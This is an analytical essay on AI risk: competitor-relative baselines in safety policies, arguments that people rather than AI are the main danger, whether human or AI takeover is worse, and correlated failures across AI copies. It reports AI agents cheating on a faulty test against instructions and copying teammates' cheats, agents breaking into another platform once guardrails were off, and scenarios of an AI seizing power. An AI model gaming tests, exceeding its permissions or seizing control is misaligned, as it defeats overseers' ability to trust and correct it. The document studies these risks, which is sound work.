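Several companies' safety policies use a moving baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with a safety policy refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

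Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, but the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's regular risk reports are now meant to cover a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small. This change partly answers the objection about moving baselines.

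Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. The September version, which Anterola and colleagues still used in July 2026, lets the company adjust its protection against model theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit a similar comparison. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to consider open models when deciding how well to guard its own model against theft. They find it less clear whether the code allows this when a company decides what its model should refuse to do. The distinction makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one that is free to download, but a model that answers dangerous questions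 can harm people even if no one steals it.

### What a lone safeguard prevents

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard may achieve almost nothing, yet it takes time and money to build and sometimes blocks legitimate requests. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, a determined criminal will use that one. A company that adds safeguards may also lose customers to one that doesn't, which could leave the public less protected.

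Another argument is about honesty. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company's policy always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research group that also published the analysis by Williams and colleagues, says that candor about such limits is better than commitments a company would not keep. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

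How much harm a safeguard prevents when only one model has it is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the type of harm. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year ask a guarded model for help, and after it refuses, 900 of them find an unguarded one. The safeguard still keeps 100 from getting help. Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals always know which model is the most dangerous, or can always switch easily. They also note that a criminal may get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

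The argument is weakest for accidents. Somebody who gets sound medical advice from one chatbot has no reason to look for another that gives bad advice, so if the first chatbot's developer drops its safeguards, more people are exposed to harm. The same is true of AI systems that might escape human control. If one such system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones together have a chance of almost 2%. *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept more bluntly, drawing an analogy with a badly secured laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Biologists sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, but Williams and colleagues point out that they do so under strict regulation.

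Companies may also misjudge one another. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was not certain whether the model had crossed the relevant danger threshold. It would have even more trouble judging a competitor's model and safeguards, some of which the competitor may keep secret. It would also have a commercial reason to think poorly of them.

Even if every developer judged correctly, each could excuse itself by citing the others. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one of them stops, the risk is still 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions sum to 9.6 points, so nobody takes responsibility for the remaining risk of nearly 90 points.

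Meta's policy of February 2025 places a model at the highest danger level only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, each model can stay below that level because the other makes the same threat possible. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger in including competitors' unreleased models in the baseline, since each company could then be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

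OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits the damage, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower theirs.

### Fixed dates, total limits and shared responsibility

A fixed baseline date is the easiest remedy because a company can adopt it alone. OpenAI already uses one in its threshold for biology, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In the example with 100 deaths a year, a company that allowed an increase of up to 25% over the original toll would have to act at the third release, when the toll reaches 133.

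Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed comparison period for a different measurement, the speed of AI progress. In their data, the choice of period changes the result. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 at 3.3 times the pace Anthropic had kept between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at only about 1.5 times the pace between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

A fixed date also becomes less useful once several models have passed the threshold, because the comparison then shows little about what the next model would change. A company still needs to know that, so it should report results against both the fixed date and the models already available.

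Limiting the total risk gets closest to what the public cares about, and a government could borrow the limit from another industry or set its own. But somebody would have to estimate the total, which is much harder than estimating a difference, and then divide it among companies. Such a rule would also reward whoever released a model first. Suppose the limit is 150 deaths a year and existing models have already raised the toll from 100 to 148. A new company whose model would add 5 could not release it, while the companies whose models added the 48 could keep theirs on the market.

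Under joint responsibility, an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying that others are doing the same. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of five asbestos mines. A man worked at each mine in turn and developed cancer. Exposure at any two of the mines was enough to cause it, so each owner could argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at that owner's mine. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable. The same principle could apply to AI companies whose models all contributed to one injury, though it would be hard to enforce if nobody knew which models an attacker had used.

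Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard that would apply the principle before anyone is hurt. Any model that can complete the simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards, regardless of what competitors have released. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's own cyber threshold, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview performed better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack but crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks.

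A minimum standard needs an enforcer, and none exists yet. California's law penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety policy, but not for having a weaker policy than its competitors. A company deciding whether to release a model may have to take other companies' models as given, but a government can set rules for all of them at once. The relevant comparison for a government is therefore between the total harm with those rules and without them.

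## The argument that people are the real danger

Many commentators treat people as the only part of AI risk worth worrying about. This view reached a wide audience in September 2026, during the dispute that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, wrote online that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger agreed in a post that gave his estimate of more than 10% within ten years. In that post, which Marcus reproduces, he also admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want.

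The post drew about 37 million views. Franzen cites a poll dated September 9 in which 64% of about 2,300 people thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. However, critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions about AI.

Franzen gives two reasons for his calm. He thinks an AI powerful enough to end the human race would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". He also thinks that if it attacked anyway, people could fight back with other powerful AIs on their side. The first reason assumes that good values come with intelligence. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the usual reply that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. An AI could work out that people want to live without caring whether they do. The second reason depends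 on somebody having aligned those AIs, which is the problem that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan to solve.

Hiltzik writes that "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about", because everything an AI system does comes down to human activity at some level. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI had switched off the guardrails that would have stopped them. Hiltzik also cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and found that all three threats require human action, though they also wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

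Hiltzik is right that people made the break-in possible. But a missing guardrail doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company once they got out. The agents are dangerous even if people are to blame for letting them out, so it makes sense to want both more careful people and stronger safeguards.

Marcus argues that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. Separately, he argues that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", because investors put in billions more each time. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The source of a story may be a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

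These replies, and the four arguments below, do different things to the case for worrying about AI:

| Argument | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| A very capable AI would value people | Lowers the estimated risk |
| Nobody has explained how AI could kill everyone | Lowers the estimated risk |
| The same reasoning would condemn corporations and states | Weakens one argument for the risk |
| AI is dangerous only through human failings | Moves effort to those failings |
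| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Gives the risk lower priority |
| Human rule might be no better than AI rule | Adds a second risk |

### Human failings

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a formal version of the thought behind Hiltzik's column. They call it the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers limited knowledge and attention as well as vices such as recklessness, and it can belong to an organization as well as a person. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

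1. AI can threaten human survival only if human failings contribute.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by correcting those failings.
3. So people can reduce the threat by correcting those failings.
4. They already have other reasons to correct them.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.
6. So there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

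Premise 4 is easy to accept because careless testing, blind trust in software and self-serving regulation do harm whether or not AI could end the world.

Premise 1 is harder to pin down. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and do nothing reckless, but whose results become dangerous when combined. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance. To make the argument useful, its defenders have to specify which failings matter, and finding that out may require studying the scenarios they want people to neglect.

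Line 3 also provides too little support for Premise 5. Line 3 is only that correcting human failings would reduce the threat, with no indication of how much. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and better habits would halve it. The remaining 5% would still justify a great deal of effort.

People may also not be able to correct their failings in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. People can learn from accidents with most technologies, but they may get only one chance with a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that many serious AI risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. That is a good reason to regulate AI companies, but it doesn't justify ending research into what their systems might do.

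The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues treat these replies as a separate argument, that people will pass several checkpoints at which they can still stop. They doubt the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, since it could make money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. The decision whether to build one looks like a more promising checkpoint. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use it.

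So "people decide what gets built" can be an argument for restraint. Coxon's own complaint was about people, since he thought two companies were behaving irresponsibly with a dangerous technology.

### Distraction

Another argument concedes for the moment that AI might cause extinction, and objects to people talking about it so much:

1. Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harms AI does now.
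2. Those harms deserve the attention and money more.
3. So people should talk less about extinction.

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a well-known version of this argument. Swoboda and colleagues break its first premise into the claims that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. They find little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Their point also weakens Marcus's claim about investors, since funding can rise alongside talk of extinction without being caused by it. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems in 2024, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

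The best experimental evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom.
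- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans and repeated the main measurements from the first two.

Participants in one group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human survival. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. In Study 3, they rated all three.

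The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is what happened to them, compared with the control group:

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First measurement | Study 3 |
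|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

The significance results are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, because with so many tests some would look significant by luck. Only the drop in impact supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff after that correction (P = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

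This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about weeks of saturation coverage like that of September 2026. It also can't settle the dispute about money, because people can rate two dangers highly at once, but money spent on one isn't available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

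Häggström points out that concern about one field can increase total funding, so it isn't obvious that the fields compete, even for money. Suppose donors give $70 million to work on AI's present harms and $30 million to work on extinction risk, and growing alarm about AI then raises those figures to $90 million and $60 million. The share going to present harms falls from 70% to 60%, but the amount rises by $20 million.

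Häggström cites two early studies that are consistent with this view. Grunewald tracked measures of attention and funding after the open letters about AI risk in spring 2023 and found that work on AI ethics gained support during the rest of the year, though other events could explain the increase. Friedrich ran an experiment and found that people who had read about AI safety were more willing to support work on AI ethics.

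The argument relies on its second premise more than its defenders usually admit. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, who dismisses extinction from AI as a "ghost story". If she is right, almost any money spent on preventing it is wasted. But then the argument depends on denying the risk, and its supporters have to defend that denial on its merits. If there is even a modest chance that she is wrong, the stakes are large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that until recently he worried more about climate change. He nonetheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

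Companies outside AI routinely deal with near and distant dangers at the same time. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, describe a chemical manufacturer that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that could end its business. No competent board would tell an executive to stop raising the second problem until the first was fixed. Sætra and Danaher do think the distraction argument would be serious if public or regulatory attention were scarce. The two sides could then at least debate how scarce it is.

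*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects that the two kinds of danger may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other threats to survival worse. For example, if deepfakes led people to distrust official warnings, a pandemic could kill more of them. Work against deepfakes would then reduce both dangers, and the two camps would have less to disagree about.

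### Corporations and states

Large organizations can already do things that no individual can, and their goals often conflict with the public's, yet humanity has survived them. Katja Grace turned this observation into an argument in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes the standard case for extinction from AI and substitutes corporations:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so pays.
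2. Their goals, such as revenue, differ from what people want, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones.
3. They are far more capable than any individual.
4. So they will probably take control of the future and ruin it.

Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to wipe out humanity. Grace concludes that the standard case for AI risk proves too much unless its defenders can name a difference that makes AI more dangerous than corporations. She suggests it might matter that corporations consist of people, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over.

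An oil company can carry out a plan only if its employees go along with it, and they need breathable air as much as anyone. They can refuse, resign or, like Coxon, tell the public. An AI system that worked through copies of itself would not depend on human staff in the same way.

Coordination is a second difference. A corporation employs a tiny fraction of humanity, and its managers spend much of their time getting people with different interests to cooperate. A company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers allow, and the copies may work together more easily. But they might not unite against people. A reader of Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* commented that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but never do, because they have little in common besides being smart. An AI that tried to recruit others for a coup would have to reveal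 its plan to each of them, and any of them might report it. This is a good reply to stories that assume all AIs are on the same side, though it is less reassuring if they are all copies with the same aims.

Grace also doubts that intelligence by itself brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the team. An AI somewhat smarter than any person might therefore remain a very good employee whose owner collects the wages. But Grace thinks that AI systems together as capable as a million human civilizations probably could take over.

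Governments may be a better comparison than corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the most powerful human organizations are states, which have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. In a comment under the reply, its author imagines contact with a sister Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. If its inhabitants asked whether larger organizations were safe, telling them only about corporations would be misleading.

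The fact that we are still here is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose nuclear weapons carry a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 80 years without one is then 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. People who survived those years would naturally feel that the system worked, even though they had faced about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

No government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever, but the reply to Grace calls it possible, though not probable, that new technology will change this. AI could weaken one of the main limits on states and corporations, which is that rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed employees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that even if developers learn to align AI with particular people or groups,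 civilization could still drift toward outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. Humanity has survived powerful organizations so far, but those organizations needed people, so this record doesn't show that it would do well under ones that don't.

Grace's argument therefore doesn't rule out the risk. It shows that anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain which limits on human organizations AI would escape. She still considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

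### Human descendants

The economist Robin Hanson asks why people should fear a future that belongs to AI more than one that belongs to their own descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
3. In the next century or so, technology and the economy will start to change more than fifty times faster.

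If Hanson is right, people will soon have descendants with very different values, even without AI. Some of those descendants may arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and be more powerful than them. Hanson admits a sudden AI takeover would be faster, and less likely to respect the property of the humans it left behind. But he doubts it can matter much whether descendants come from "metal and math" or from parents. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people should leave their artificial descendants free to adapt and to choose what they become.

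A reader of Hanson's post pointed out a difference missing from his list. In the sudden takeover, all humans die, whereas ordinary cultural change replaces old values mostly as the people who hold them die of other causes. Someone could not mind what people believe in 2200 and still object strongly to being killed in 2035. Hanson replies that fast-changing human descendants might be dangerous too. If AIs are much less aligned than such descendants would be, he asks, how sure is anyone that the descendants would spare the older generation?

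As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's wider argument, people who fear AI expect it to be more likely than future humans to commit murder, seize power and create a worthless future. Hanson thinks AIs' behavior and values would be no worse in these ways, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith accepts that such prejudice is a danger but finds part of the argument weak. Companies may train AI to fit into human jobs without giving it human values, and laws against murder may not restrain AI systems that control most of the weapons.

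Carlsmith then grants Hanson the other part and supposes that human values really would drift until people created a world that everyone alive today would find worthless, even after careful reflection. That would be terrible news about human descendants, but it wouldn't make AI any safer, so someone who cares about the future would have two problems to solve.

Hanson's supporters can reply that earlier generations should not have had this kind of control. Most people are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, and a future race that loved suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve if they understood everything. Perhaps a patient explanation could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, rejecting slavery was an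 improvement by his own standards. But Hanson holds that reason has little to do with how values change, so it is hard to see why he is so comfortable with the result. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control what future people will value.

### Human takeover

A more immediate worry is that somebody could use AI to seize power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson considers AI takeover a serious risk but leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He argues that current AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward those traits, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. And a superhuman AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who took its advice might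 avoid them too.

Davidson recognizes the problem with comparing the average AI to the average person, which is that an AI or person that has seized power is not average. The AI's alignment training has at least partly failed, and the person is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 AI systems have good values, but only 60 of 100 people do. A good AI or a good person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing power, a bad AI has a 1 in 10 chance, and a bad person has a 1 in 100 chance. The probability that an AI that seizes power has good values is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 1), or about 8%. For a person who seizes power, it is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.4), or about 13%. The human ruler is more likely to have good values, even though a larger share of AI systems have them, because a bad AI is ten times as likely as a bad person to seize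 power.

Davidson answers that bad values are not the main reason an AI would take over. An AI with good values might seize power to do good if it lacked the habit of accepting human control. If good AIs in the example had a 1 in 20 chance of seizing power, the probability that an AI ruler had good values would rise to 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1), or about 82%, but AI takeovers would also be about five times as common. Showing that an AI ruler would be less bad therefore doesn't show that an AI takeover is less likely.

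He also warns that future AI may be less kind than the systems he had in mind, because developers are likely to train it largely on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than decency. In the comments on the original post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalled that earlier discussions had concluded the opposite, that human takeover was probably better.

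Most decisions don't require settling whether AI or people are the greater danger. If the chance of an AI takeover is 5% and the chance of a human one is another 5%, the total chance of losing control is about 10%, and both risks are worth reducing. The ranking matters when a precaution lowers one risk but raises the other. Making an AI obey its owner in everything lowers the chance that it will seize power for itself, but it also means the AI would help an owner who wanted to become a dictator. Rules that left powerful AI under the control of very few people could create a similar danger.

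Some measures might avoid that trade. A developer could train an AI to accept correction and shutdown but refuse to help anyone, including the developer, take power illegally. Davidson suggests changing how developers train AI to write software. They could place it in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how honestly and considerately it behaved, instead of having it work alone for an automatic score. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to create a good future if it succeeded.

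## How correlated and extreme losses change the comparison

Comparisons between AI and people usually rest on averages, such as crashes per million miles or correct diagnoses per hundred patients. Averages don't show whether failures happen together. A program that makes 10 mistakes every day has the same average as one that makes none for 99 days and then 1,000 on the 100th, but a hospital can plan for 10 mistakes a day more easily than for 1,000 at once. This is a particular worry with AI because many copies of one model can fail for the same reason at the same time. Some of the failures people fear from AI would also be so large that past records give little idea of how often to expect them.

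### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 people each make one decision a day and independently get it wrong 2% of the time. Together they average 20 mistakes a day. Replacing them with 1,000 copies of an AI model that is wrong 1% of the time cuts the average to 10, so by the usual baseline argument the copies are twice as good.

How far a day's total strays from the average depends on correlation. Write n for the number of decisions, p for the chance that each is wrong, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between any two decisions' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the number of mistakes is:

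n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent decisions. The bracket accounts for each decision's correlation with the n − 1 others. With 1,000 copies, the correlation is multiplied by 999, so even a small one can greatly increase the variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average.

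| Who decides | Average mistakes per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, ρ = 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 copies, ρ = 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 copies, ρ = 0.1 | 10 | 32 |

The people would almost never make more than 40 mistakes in a day. The correlated copies would make few mistakes on most days and far more on a few days, but ρ alone doesn't determine how many more. A confusing input might cause 110 mistakes on one day in eleven, with none on the other days. Or the copies might make about 9 mistakes on an ordinary day and all fail on one day in a thousand. Both patterns average about 10 mistakes a day with a correlation of about 0.1.

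If each mistake does the same harm regardless of what else goes wrong that day, correlation doesn't matter, and 10 mistakes are better than 20. Correlation matters when harm rises faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose the staff can repair up to 50 mistakes a day, at $100 each. Over 1,000 days, the people make 20,000 mistakes, which cost $2 million to repair. The copies that all fail on one day in a thousand need only about $900,000 of repairs, but on the bad day they leave 950 mistakes that nobody has time to fix. The copies are still the better choice if an unrepaired mistake costs less than about $1,150, which is probably true of a misfiled invoice but not of a wrong drug dose.

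Banks hold capital against this kind of loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much more they would need if their AI agents shared a base model. In its simulated case, a bank needs $2,245 of capital for a single agent. For a fleet of 256 independent agents, it needs $153 per agent, because their large losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share one base model, it needs $782 per agent, about five times as much as for independent agents.

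### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from rival companies share faults, as copies of a single model do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so if models picked at random when they erred, two models that both got a question wrong would have chosen the same wrong answer a third of the time. They did so 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

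Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Progress that lowers the error rate p may therefore raise the correlation ρ, so average losses can fall while losses on bad days grow.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people also tend to pick the same tempting wrong answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models with people directly, using games in which players gain by choosing the same thing or different things. When players had no reason to do either, the models' choices were substantially more alike than people's. Models were also much better than people at matching one another on purpose, and much worse at differing on purpose. The games tested choices rather than factual accuracy, so the results support the worry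 about shared errors but don't measure how often models make them.

Shared errors weaken the obvious safeguard of asking several models and taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen. On almost every question, 98.4% of them, at least one model was right. But the majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because models that erred usually picked the same wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote varies:

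n ÷ [1 + (n−1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding another thousand changes almost nothing.

Mixing models helps somewhat. For computer code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that adding a different model improved reliability more than adding another run of the same one, but voting achieved less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. A philosophical paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), points out that one system can contain many algorithms and do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately. A regulator who wants protection from shared errors should therefore check whether the errors differ, because counting suppliers won't show this.

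Comparing models two at a time isn't enough for this check. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models it tested failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or about 5%, compared with the 2% or so expected from the correlation between pairs. Some problems were too hard for every model, so the models failed together, like the 1,000 copies that all fail on the same day.

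### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write a program, but one of its tests was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against the instructions, by writing code designed to pass it.

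Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when a reviewer was added. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records copied it.

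Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

The effect was not universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No human team did the same work, though people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so. Still, someone who found a 7% cheating rate by testing one agent and compared it with a human employee's rate would have learned little about a team of agents.

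### One fault in every car

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan. A hundred human drivers would hardly ever stop in the road at the same time. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Gioino (2026) adds in *Fortune* that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping people for up to two hours.

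Waymo has had shared faults too. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. An earlier NHTSA report on another Waymo recall covers 3,791 vehicles and gives the same percentage.

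Correlation makes a fault worse while it lasts, but it can also make the fault much easier to remove, because the same fix works for every car. Waymo restricted freeway driving, started updating the software on June 16 and finished updating every driverless car by June 29. Nobody could retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks, and many would go back to their old habits.

Waymo's crash record already includes any harm from shared faults that have occurred. It can't include a worse fault that hasn't occurred, but we can use it to estimate how bad that fault would have to be to outweigh the safety gain so far. Waymo's cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. One fault would have to cause injury crashes in more than a fifth of the fleet to cancel that gain. The cars have had only about 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and a fault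 that caused such a crash in one car out of 70 would cancel that gain in a day.

That would be an extraordinary failure, and Waymo can reduce the danger by trying new software on a few cars first. This precaution matters more as the fleet grows, because in a fleet of a million cars, one in 70 would mean about 14,000 serious crashes. A fleet that size would also have prevented many more crashes beforehand, but no country's hospitals are ready for that many badly injured people in one day.

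### Two hazards with the same average

Peter Sandman, who wrote *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, made up two hazards in 1987 to compare. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected toll from B is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths in ten years, or 50 a year, the same as from A. Sandman thinks people will probably accept A and certainly reject B. He attributes this to "outrage", his name for how upsetting a risk is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do.

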